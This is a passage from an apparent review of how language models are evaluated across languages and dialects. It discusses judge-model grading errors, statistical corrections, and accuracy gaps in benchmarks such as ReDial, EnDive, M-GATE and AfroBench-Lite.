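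The same project shows how hard it is to keep items equally difficult across languages. On maths problems, the judges did better in low-resource languages than in English. The researchers think this is because the model that wrote the wrong solutions made cruder mistakes in those languages, and the judges could spot them more easily.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) also avoids human grading. It spoils a good answer, for example by cutting off the end, changing a number or repeating sentences. A judge model then chooses between the two versions, once in each order. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose the original 83.5% of the time in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. Its choices in the two orders matched for 48% of the pairs in Swahili, compared with 63% in English.

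These results come from one small judge and only ten original answers per language, so the exact percentages are unreliable. They are also probably optimistic, since real wrong answers are often harder to recognise than spoiled ones.

The reward models that Gureja and colleagues tested varied more. Accuracy here means how often a model agreed with the human preferences recorded for the original English answers. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3 points for general-purpose chat models acting as judges and by more than 8 for models trained specifically as reward models. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% across the languages, but Tülu 2, an open model, scored 73.6% in German and 57.5% in Persian, where guessing would give 50%. The test includes no languages from sub-Saharan Africa.

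Dialect can cause similar errors. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American English (AAE) and mainstream American English. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4% lower on average for AAE, and they often scored an AAE text below its mainstream counterpart. An evaluator who used such a model to grade answers written in AAE would measure the model's bias as well as the quality of the answers.

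Researchers often skip the checks that would reveal these problems. Doğruöz and colleagues reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human grades or an answer key in at least one language, but not always in the languages that mattered. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages and checked it against people only in English. Eight papers reported no such check, including three that used a judge to grade low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba.

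### Reducing and correcting the judge's errors

One remedy is to rewrite the judge's instructions for other languages. Caciolai and colleagues noticed that GAIA2's original instructions contained only English examples, which might lead the judge to reject correct answers in other languages. They removed this bias towards English and tested the new instructions on agent runs that people had already graded. In English, the new instructions changed one of 462 verdicts. In the other languages, they didn't test the original instructions for comparison, so we can't tell how much the rewriting helped.

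The judge still treated languages slightly differently. People had passed 65.4% of the 153 runs. The judge passed 66.7% of the same runs in English and 62.1% when they were translated into Hindi. This false gap of 4.6 points comes from only seven verdicts, so its size is uncertain. Agreement with the human grades was high in every language, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 to 0.97. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) But people had graded only the English runs, and the researchers assumed the same grades applied to the machine translations. The judge might do worse on text an agent had originally written in Hindi.

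A second remedy is to measure the judge's errors in each language and reverse the formula:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1} .$$

In the false-gap example, this correction raises the Swahili pass rate from 66% back to 80%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose Swahili speakers grade 50 answers and find 40 correct and 10 wrong, and the judge passes 32 of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. The estimated specificity is 0.90, but with only ten wrong answers its 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. Across that interval, the corrected accuracy ranges from 65% to 82%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity. An evaluator who plans to use this correction should therefore have people grade extra answers that are probably wrong.

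*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get more from a small number of human grades. The method combines them with a much larger set of answers that only the judge has graded, and estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It restricts each of the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the human grades, which keeps a few unlucky grades from producing an extreme estimate.

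In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, including prediction-powered inference. That is roughly the benefit of 10% more human grades. Estimating separately for answers on which the judge was more confident and less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. Shen and colleagues did not group the answers by language, although their method would allow it. The range allowed for the judge's error rate is wider when there are few human grades. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude the true rate and bias the estimate, but a very wide range does little to improve the estimate.

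If nobody who speaks the language is available to grade answers, the evaluator can still calculate bounds on the model's true accuracy. Suppose the judge passes 66% of Swahili answers, and its sensitivity is somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.60 and 0.90. The true accuracy would then be between 47% and 80%. Such a wide range is a good reason to choose questions that need no judge, such as maths problems with a single numerical answer. Doğruöz and colleagues also recommend using a judge model only when no existing measure works as well.

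## Accuracy gaps between dialects of one language

Most researchers who measure dialect gaps avoid judge models by using questions with fixed answers. They still have to decide who writes the dialect versions and which questions to count, and both choices strongly affect the size of the gap they report.

### ReDial

Lin and colleagues built ReDial, the test that includes the school-series problem, from 1,216 questions taken from seven benchmarks. Two benchmarks require writing short Python programs, two contain school maths problems and two test logical deduction. The seventh, AsyncHow, involves working out the shortest time in which someone could finish a set of tasks when some can overlap.

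Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote the questions, and those with a background in computer science handled the programming ones. The writers had to keep every number, name and unit, but could add or drop filler words. Another AAE speaker then checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that it was correct by comparing the essential information in the two versions. GPT-4o flagged further possible mismatches for a person to inspect, and faulty rewrites went back to the writers. The eleven writers who gave details about themselves were all between 23 and 35 and had university degrees, and nine were men, so the test reflects how a fairly narrow group writes.

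The team tested 13 models between September and December 2024, so the results are dated. On average, the models solved 59.7% of the Standard English questions and 52.9% of the AAE ones. The average drop ranged from 5.8 points on logic to 9.0 on AsyncHow. The paper's summary tables swap the labels for maths and logic, so the logic figure here comes from the detailed results. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the gap when the prompt also included an instruction to think step by step.

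| Model | Standard English | AAE | Gap (points) | Gap with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7% | 21.4% | 8.3 | 5.3 |

Step-by-step prompting narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others. OpenAI's o1 had the smallest gap of these six models. The researchers did not give it the step-by-step prompt because it is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

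### One benchmark behind most of GPT-4o's drop

One AsyncHow problem asks how quickly someone could go fishing for the first time. They must drive to a shop (10 minutes), compare rods (30), buy a rod (5), buy bait (5), drive to a lake (20) and rent a boat (15). They can buy the rod and bait at the same time, so the answer is 80 minutes, not 85. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of these problems in Standard English and 31.2% in African American English (AAE).

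The pass rates for each benchmark show how much this one task affected the total. The next table gives the net number of extra questions each model failed in AAE.

| Model and prompt | AsyncHow (240 questions) | Other six benchmarks (976 questions) | All (1,216 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 113 | 28 | 141 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| o1 | 4 | 28 | 32 |

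The three totals of 28 are a coincidence, because the losses fell on different benchmarks. LogicBench, one of the logic tests, accounted for 19 of o1's 28 losses and 7 of GPT-4o's with the ordinary prompt. Step-by-step prompting and the switch to o1 reduced the gap, but almost all of the reduction came from AsyncHow. On the other six benchmarks, the gap stayed at about 2.9 points.

GPT-4o may have failed on AsyncHow because the AAE wording led it to answer without working through the steps. Telling it to think step by step raised its AAE score from 31.2% to 66.2% but made little difference in Standard English (78.3% to 76.2%). On GSM8K, one of the maths benchmarks, Llama-3.1-70B seems to have skipped the steps in Standard English instead. With the ordinary prompt, it solved 68.0% of the problems in Standard English and 92.0% in AAE. The step-by-step prompt raised its Standard English score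 to 86.7%. Some of the differences between the two varieties may therefore depend on whether the wording happens to make a model work through the steps, rather than on whether it understands the dialect.

### Why synthetic versions showed smaller drops

Lin and colleagues also investigated what made the AAE questions harder. They added typing errors to the Standard English questions until three models assigned them probabilities as low as those of the AAE versions. The two larger models still did better on the misspelled questions than on the AAE versions, so the text's low probability does not fully explain the gap.

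They then used the Multi-VALUE program to add AAE grammar to the Standard English questions. The models generally lost more accuracy as the program applied more of its rules. Even with every rule applied, four of the five models tested lost less accuracy than they did on the versions AAE speakers wrote.

Phrasing may explain part of the difference. For example, the speakers often replaced "encode the final answer" with "wrap that answer up". *Up*, *in*, *gon* and *gotta* were among the words that best distinguished the AAE questions from the Standard ones. The frequency of such words in a question predicted GPT-4o's losses slightly better than the frequency of 12 well-known AAE words did, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.26 in absolute value. Both correlations are weak, so this is only modest evidence that phrasing matters more than the well-known features of AAE.

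Some of the changed phrases were instructions about the form of the answer. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark rather than an instruction to use that name. A function with the wrong name can fail every test even if its code is otherwise correct. That would still serve the user badly, but it would be a failure to follow instructions rather than a failure of reasoning.

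Register may also affect accuracy. One AAE programming question in ReDial includes "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?", while its Standard English version uses formal, textbook-style language. ReDial has no informal Standard English version, so its results cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

Asking the models to rephrase each question in Standard English before answering did not close the gap. Rephrasing generally raised scores on both versions, but AAE scores with rephrasing were still lower than Standard English scores without it. It also made the answers longer and therefore more expensive.

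### Changed answers and lost accuracy

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to study grammar on its own. They converted questions from BoolQ, MMLU and SciQ (a set of science exam questions) into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Southern, Indian and Singaporean English. They left the answer options and any reading passages in Standard English. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

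The study's abstract reports that accuracy falls by "up to" 20%. Like the 7.7% figure for GPT-4o-mini in AAE, this covers only the questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard English, so it leaves out any that the model got right only in the dialect.

The largest of these drops is 21.6 points, for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English. Gemma answered 3,957 of the 11,612 questions (34.1%) correctly in Standard English, but got about 855 of those wrong in Singaporean English. Its accuracy on all 11,612 questions was still 34.1%, so it must have correctly answered about 855 questions that it had missed in Standard English.

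In general, suppose a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right in the standard variety. In the dialect, it loses a share $\ell$ of those correct answers and corrects a share $g$ of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,g - a\,\ell .$$

The 20% headline figure is $\ell$ alone. For Gemma, $a$ is 0.341, $\ell$ is 0.216 and $g$ is about 0.112, so its overall accuracy did not change. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25%, not far below Gemma's 34.1%, so Gemma was probably guessing on many questions. Almost any rewording would change some of those guesses. The same method would also appear to show a bias against Standard English, because Gemma gave wrong answers in Standard English to about 21.6% of the questions it answered correctly in Singaporean English.

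The two measures also differ for GPT-4o-mini, which scored well above chance. The table gives its drops in percentage points, counting the questions the program left unchanged.

| Variety of English | BoolQ, all questions | BoolQ, only those right in Standard | MMLU, all questions | MMLU, only those right in Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Appalachian | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
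| Southern | 1.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| African American | 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Indian | 2.3 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Singaporean | 3.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

The drops over all questions are the better measure of lost accuracy. They are small but consistent. Apart from Gemma on MMLU, no model gained accuracy in any dialect on any of the three benchmarks. The largest was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singaporean English.

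Another of the study's tables leaves out the unchanged questions but compares the results with the Standard English score for the whole benchmark. By that comparison, GPT-4o-mini loses 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English. However, the 6,772 changed questions were harder than average. GPT-4o-mini answered 66.5% of them correctly in Standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, so the real loss was 1.1 points. For AAE, the same correction reduces the loss from 2.3 points to 1.9.

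### Three grammar rules

Pan and colleagues also applied grammar rules one at a time. They attribute most of the loss in several dialects to three rules:

- Existential *it* replaces *there*, as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid".
- Zero copula drops a form of *be*, as in "Which fraction greater than 2 over 5?"
- *Y'all* replaces *you*, as in "can y'all drive with a beer in texas".

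GPT-4o-mini answered all three examples correctly in Standard English and incorrectly after the change. On questions where a rule applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the full set of dialect rules, and for 64% to 85% in the American dialects. This analysis again included only questions answered correctly in Standard English, so random switches to a wrong answer count as losses.

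The three rules also apply to few questions. Of about 32,700 questions, existential *it* applies to 1,629, *y'all* to 1,377, and the tested form of zero copula to 5,911. The rules may explain much of the accuracy loss on those questions, but not on the many questions without these structures. A developer who fixed only a model's handling of these rules would probably leave much of the dialect gap in place.

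### A control for ordinary rewording

The study by Pan and colleagues lacks a control that paraphrases the questions within Standard English. For example, "Can you drive with a beer in Texas?" could become "Is it legal to drive in Texas with a beer?" If such paraphrases lowered accuracy as much as the dialect versions did, the models would be sensitive to wording in general. Only a larger drop for the dialect versions would suggest that the dialect itself lowers accuracy.

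Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, included such a control in a test of email assistants. They had a language model write four plain paraphrases of each request and used Multi-VALUE to produce versions in four varieties of English. They measured how the score changed on three tests. The first has 400 questions about real emails, ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which the assistant must use software tools, and WorkBench has 90 office tasks. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, with changes in percentage points.

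| Version of the request | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Four Standard English paraphrases (range) | −0.5 to +0.3 | −9.0 to +1.3 | −2.6 to +4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

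On the email questions, all four dialects lowered accuracy, while the paraphrases made almost no difference. This is the best evidence in these studies that dialect features, and not just changes in wording, lower a 2026 model's accuracy. The tool-use results are less clear. On ToolTalk, one paraphrase lowered the score by 9 points, so only the Indian English result falls outside the range of the paraphrase controls. On WorkBench, only the Singapore English result falls outside that range.

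The researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons, but seven of the 12 dialect results were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

To answer a question about emails, the system retrieves five emails and then writes an answer from them. Dialect wording lowered the chance of retrieving the right email by 0.9 points on average, but it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Most of the added errors therefore arose after the system had found the email it needed.

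These dialect versions are a deliberate worst case because the program applied its rules at the highest density. Some sentences may be garbled. A language model checked that the versions kept their meaning, but the two researchers who reviewed a sample of rewrites looked only at changes of style. The plain paraphrases are an imperfect control for dialect versions that change most of a sentence, because they stay close to the original wording.

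Indirect requests in Standard English, which hint at what the user wants, were more damaging than dialect. They lowered scores by 3.2 points on the email questions, 22.4 on ToolTalk and 10.7 on WorkBench.

### Dialect questions written by a model

In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) covered more tasks by having GPT-4o write the dialect versions. Given three example sentences for each dialect, the model converted questions from 12 benchmarks into African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Singaporean English. Native speakers gave 120 of the results average scores above 6 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. The team then removed versions that were nearly identical to the original. They tested five models in the preprint and seven in the version published in November 2025.

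The preprint's scores come from fixed answer keys or program tests, but its Standard English scores are unreliable as baselines. HumanEval has 164 programming questions, and the filter left only 26 of them in African American English (AAE). DeepSeek-v3 scored 92.31% in AAE, which is 24 out of 26. Its reported Standard English score is 94.10%, which is impossible for a single run on either 26 or 164 questions. Llama-3-8B's Standard English scores are the same for every dialect, although the filter removed different questions from each, so the gaps compare scores on different sets of questions.

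Some of the largest gaps are implausible. GPT-4o scored 57.3% on GSM8K in African American English (AAE) and 89.3% in Standard English, a gap of 32 points. But it scored 94.7% on ReDial's sample from the same benchmark, for which speakers of the dialect wrote the AAE text. GPT-4o-mini's gap on GSM8K in *EnDive* was 53 points with an ordinary prompt, but with step-by-step prompting it scored 90.0% in AAE and 89.5% in Standard English. Difficulty with the dialect would be unlikely to disappear so completely. The gaps may have arisen because the models showed their working in some conditions and not in others.

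*EnDive* does show that accuracy can vary by dialect and task, but its baselines are too uncertain to give the size of any gap.

### Dialects of Bengali

Regional dialects of other languages can differ from the standard variety much more than English dialects do, and they often have no agreed spelling. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on nine regional dialects of Bengali. It used 400 questions, each in standard Bengali and all nine dialects, for a total of 4,000 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the standard questions from templates. Software translated most of them into the dialects, people translated the rest, and speakers from each region corrected the results.

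In the study, a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each model's answer to the dialect question with the same model's answer to the standard question, and scored the dialect answer out of 10. Understanding the question counted for 3 points, factual correctness for 2.5, completeness for 2, clarity for 1.5 and length for 1. People rechecked the scores for which the judge's confidence was lowest. A model that gives equally wrong answers to both versions loses no points, so the study doesn't measure accuracy.

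The average score was 5.44 out of 10 for Chittagong, the hardest dialect, and 7.68 for Tangail, the easiest. The difference of 2.2 points is more informative than either score alone, since the judge used the same scale for both. The scores are not percentages of correct answers. They also do not show how far each dialect falls below standard Bengali, because the researchers did not score a second answer to the same question in standard Bengali. Two acceptable answers can differ in length and detail, so even an unchanged question might score below 10.

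Larger models did not always do better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 5.12 on Chittagong questions, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 8.32. A scoring rule might explain part of this gap, because refusals and answers mainly in another script, even correct ones, received zero. Without a count of these zeros, it is unclear whether the larger model misunderstood the dialect or lost points for refusing or using another script.

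### Dialects of Vietnamese and other languages

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 items with fixed answers, which people from six dialect regions rewrote into 2,400 dialect versions. The items covered reading comprehension, multiple-choice questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and recognising emotions. On average, the models scored 2.8 points lower in the dialects than in standard Vietnamese.

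The average conceals large differences between regions. Scores fell by 6.2 points for the dialect group around Quang Binh and Hue in central Vietnam, and by 4.7 for the neighbouring group to its north. They rose by 0.4 for the northern dialect, on which standard Vietnamese is largely based. People rewrote the northern versions too, so these serve as a rough control and suggest that rewriting alone does not lower scores. However, the northern versions changed the text less than the central ones did, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of dialect from that of the amount of rewording.

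Two features of the test may exaggerate the gap. The researchers favoured items containing words that vary by region, so ordinary questions would probably show smaller drops. Reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost the original meaning and 21.4% had kept it only partly. If the researchers did not correct all of these, some answers marked wrong may be reasonable responses to the changed question.

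Other tests cover more varieties. Tran and colleagues describe DialectBench (2024) as covering 281 language varieties and ten kinds of task. They also mention two Arabic tests, AraDiCE, which covers three dialects, and DialectalArabicMMLU, which covers five. Broad collections can show where problems may exist, but a gap between two dialects is hard to interpret unless the same questions appear in both.

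The choice of measure can also change which model looks more robust. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by dividing the dialect score by the standard score. On ReDial, the gap between Standard English and AAE is larger for GPT-4o than for Mistral-7B, at 11.6 points against 8.3. But GPT-4o's AAE score is 86% of its Standard English score, compared with only 72% for Mistral-7B. Publishing both scores lets readers calculate either measure. Mizumoto and colleagues also found that models which take spoken input tended to handle dialects well when the text models they were built on did.

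### Whether newer models are closing the gap

Some results suggest that dialect gaps are shrinking. On ReDial, o1's gap was less than a quarter of GPT-4o's. In the Vietnamese study, GPT-4o was the most accurate and most stable of the ten models, with an average gap of about 1 point. High accuracy also limits the possible gap, since a model that answers 98% of dialect questions correctly can score at most 2 points higher in the standard variety.

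But o1's advantage over GPT-4o came almost entirely from AsyncHow, and the gap on the other benchmarks did not shrink. The 2026 email results show gaps of similar size, 2.6 to 3.9 points for gpt-5.6-terra, though for different tasks and dialects. Across the email questions and ToolTalk, gpt-5.6-terra, the strongest model in that study, had significant drops in six of eight dialect comparisons, while the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 had none. Significance depends on noise as well as the size of the drop, so this does not prove that Kimi handles dialects better, but it suggests that evaluators should not assume the most accurate model is also the most robust.

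Reasoning therefore seems to remove some large failures, especially on problems where a model would otherwise answer too quickly. It is less clear whether reasoning also removes the smaller gap of about 3 points. None of these studies tested the leading models of December 2026, so the size of those models' dialect gaps is unknown.

ReDial, with 1,216 question pairs, is large enough to provide a first answer. If a model answers only one of the two versions correctly in 10% of pairs, about 860 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. Evaluators would also need to add informal Standard English versions as a control, and harder questions for models that now solve nearly all of the existing ones.

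## Accuracy gaps between languages

Changing the language of a text usually lowers a model's accuracy more than changing the dialect does, but the loss can come from reading the language or from writing in it. To isolate reading, da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave five models the same articles in 18 languages but kept the questions, the reference answers and the models' replies in English.

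The 150 articles come from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish in more than 1,000 languages. Their human translators often live in or near the communities they write for, so the test includes fluent translations in languages that most benchmarks leave out, such as Fon in Benin and Ayacucho Quechua in Peru. But religious text makes up much of the training data in many small languages, so these articles may be easier for the models than local newspaper articles.

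The main result covers questions that require an inference, a combination of several paragraphs or a grasp of the article's purpose. The score, Token-F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference has $a$ words, the answer has $b$, and they share $c$, then

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{a+b}.$$

For example, suppose the reference answer is "They moved to escape drought" and a model answers "They left because rain had failed". The model's answer is right, but it shares only one word with the reference and scores 0.18.

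The models averaged a Token-F1 score of 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 less with articles in the 16 target languages, a drop of about 17%. Token-F1 gives partial credit and penalises rewording, so this drop doesn't mean that the models got 17% fewer questions right. The table shows the average gap for each of Joshi and colleagues' resource classes, including Portuguese, which served as a second baseline.

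| Resource class | Languages | Gap from English |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Portuguese, Basque | 0.063 |
| 3 | Georgian, Cebuano | 0.070 |
| 2 | Icelandic, Maltese, Haitian Creole, Swahili, Xhosa, Amharic | 0.065 |
| 1 | Nepali, Samoan, Guarani, Malagasy, Aymara | 0.085 |
| 0 | Fon | 0.104 |

Languages with fewer resources tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation between resource level and gap size was −0.59, with a wide 95% interval of −0.85 to −0.14. Ayacucho Quechua, which the researchers could not assign to a resource class, had the largest gap, about 0.120. Swahili's gap was about 0.045, smaller than Portuguese's.

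### Wording and comprehension

Portuguese had a gap of 0.061. Current models are unlikely to have that much trouble reading Portuguese, so much of the headline gap probably has another cause. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can reuse the article's exact words, while one that reads the Portuguese version has to translate and may choose synonyms.

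The results by question type fit this explanation. The gap was 0.242 on questions about a detail stated in the text, where exact wording matters most, and only 0.044 on questions about the article's purpose. On yes-or-no questions, where wording doesn't matter, accuracy fell by 2.4 points, although their answers are also easier to guess. The researchers report that measures based on meaning also showed a gap, but they give no figures.

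Comparing the other languages with Portuguese removes much of this problem, because the models have to translate in both cases. The average gap is then only 0.016, but it is 0.043 for Fon, 0.048 for Aymara and 0.059 for Ayacucho Quechua. The choice of baseline also changes how the models compare:

| Model | Gap from English | Gap from Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 | 0.022 |
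| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 | 0.012 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, and also the largest gap. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower in English, but their scores fell less in other languages. Sonnet 5 still averaged 0.388 with articles in the target languages, slightly above the five-model average of 0.378. A user who picks a model for its small gap could therefore get worse answers in every language.

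### Checks on the comprehension gap

Models can answer some questions about an article without reading it. When the researchers gave four of the models 36 questions and no article, the average score was 0.285. Adding the article raised the score by 0.147 when it was in English and 0.087 when it was in Portuguese, but by only 0.026 in Aymara, 0.016 in Ayacucho Quechua and 0.006 in Fon. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that the models gained almost nothing from the Fon articles. The small gain is stronger evidence of a comprehension failure than the headline accuracy gap, and it is easy to miss because the models still scored well above zero.

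Repeating the test three times on 40 articles gave overall gaps of 0.073, 0.079 and 0.070, so random variation in the answers does not explain the result. Sonnet 5's gap varied more, from 0.080 to 0.111, so its exact size is less certain.

The models might also have seen some of the articles during training. The gap was 0.076 for articles published before a model's training cutoff and 0.086 for later ones. This difference is barely distinguishable from chance, but it suggests that prior exposure hides part of the gap rather than causing it. The gap grew from 0.118 to 0.146 on the same questions when the models received only the relevant paragraphs, so it did not come from the difficulty of finding a passage in a long article.

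Three of the models also answered questions about text from FLORES-200, which is not religious. The languages ranked in a similar order, and Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua again had the largest gaps.

The human ratings offer weaker support. Native English speakers compared pairs of answers to the same question from the same model, which had read the article in a different language for each answer. They preferred the answer based on the higher-resource language in 85 of 138 decisive judgements (62%). But they hardly agreed with one another when they rated single answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.07 for how adequate an answer was. The correlation between these ratings and Token-F1 was only 0.23, so small differences in Token-F1 are weak evidence of how useful an answer is.

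In a separate sample that favoured likely failures, a judge model classed 23% of the answers from target-language articles as incomplete, 7% as containing unsupported additions and 1.5% as outright contradictions. Human raters often disagreed with the judge's labels, so these shares are approximate. But if omissions are the usual failure, users who can't read the original will rarely notice them.

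### Translation and grammar

The differences between languages are much larger when models have to write in them. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on translation and grammar in 30 languages. For translation, each model translated an English text into another language and back. Three judge models compared the two English texts and scored how much of the meaning had survived, so they didn't need to know the other language. On a sample of 300 items, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional linguists, and the agreement was about as good for low-resource languages as for the others.

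On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score across all models was 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.88 for German, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of web pages. Maltese was an exception, scoring 0.74 despite a web share of about 0.003%. The researchers suggest this may be because Maltese is an official EU language, which brings it translated text and institutional support.

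In round-trip translation, a model might write odd Fijian that it can translate back into English but a Fijian speaker would struggle to understand. The scores for low-resource languages may therefore be too high.

In the grammar test, the models had to label sentences as correct or incorrect. One incorrect Finnish sentence used *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of *Thaimaahan*. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and 29 of the 53 models scored at or below zero.

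These scores look alarming mainly because the researchers chose hard sentences. Linguists wrote sentences to fool language models, and a sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five models. The researchers then kept the hardest 100 in each language. The models they retested scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on sentences that had not gone through this selection. The hard sentences show that models have blind spots, but they don't measure how often models miss errors in everyday writing. The sentences also differ between languages, so the grammar scores cannot show which languages models handle worst.

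*M-GATE* also leaves out languages without a single accepted standard. It excluded Kurdish for this reason, although Respond Crisis Translation's linguists had found some of their largest gaps in Sorani Kurdish.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026) compares models' scores across languages on a test where guessing would score 50%. The best models exceeded 98% in the languages with the most resources, but all the models scored between 60% and 69% in those with the fewest. Models given further training after pretraining did worse than the versions without it, especially in low-resource languages, so evaluators should test the version that people will use.

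On the same test, Tiny Aya still performed much better in high-resource languages. Salamanca and colleagues had reported that it drastically reduced disparities between languages, but they used different tasks and compared it with other small models. Both findings could therefore be true, since a model can have smaller gaps between languages than other small models and still work much better in French than in Wolof.

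### African languages

AfroBench-Lite covers 14 African languages and seven tasks. The table shows results that Azime and colleagues compiled for two models, both now superseded. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but the translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average | Llama 4, English | Llama 4, African average |
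|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a user's intent | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 73.9 |
| Topic classification | 89.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 49.2 | 45.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 25.0 | 24.6 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Maths | 82.4 | 59.9 | 97.6 | 65.0 |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 73.0 | 42.8 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 61.4 | 49.7 |

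GPT-4.1's gap averaged 14 points but varied widely between tasks. The model did almost as well in African languages as in English when it only had to recognise a topic or an intent, but it scored 22.5 points lower on maths.

Some of Llama 4's scores cannot be accurate measures of its ability. It solved 97.6% of the maths problems in English but scored 11.2% on English MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Its English reading score was 25.0%, the same as guessing would produce. The most likely explanation is that the model misinterpreted the prompt or that the grading program could not read its answers.

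These faults distort comparisons between languages as well as between models. Llama 4's gap in reading is only 0.4 points, probably because the test failed in every language. Without reading and MMLU, its average gap rises from 11.7 points to 17.1.

Excluding the two suspect tasks also changes the ranking of models. On all seven tasks, Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 52.6 in African languages, ahead of Llama 4. Without those two, Llama 4 leads by 61.6 to 52.2. GPT-4.1's English reading score of 73.9% is also suspicious, since the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7%. If formatting problems lowered GPT-4.1's English score more than its African ones, its true reading gap is wider than 9 points. Evaluators should check the raw answers whenever a strong model scores near or below chance in English.

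The average over 14 languages hides a wide range of scores. In topic classification, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, while scores were lowest in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. In another test, GPT-4o reliably answered Swahili prompts in Swahili, but it often switched to English or refused when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara.

Azime and colleagues compared regions using results from mSTEB, a set of tests built on FLORES-200. All three models had their lowest average score in African languages. GPT-4o averaged 77.5% on classification and comprehension tasks in African languages, compared with 93.1% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. The weaker Gemma 3 27B averaged 61.4% and 89.7%, respectively.

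The gap was wider for translation than for reading comprehension. GPT-4o's reading score in African languages was 88% of its score in that European group, while its translation scores were 70% and 56% of the European scores in the two directions. The lower figure is probably for translation out of English. The comparison is rough because the reading test covers fewer languages and the translation scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, depend partly on a language's spelling and grammar.

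### Scores across model generations

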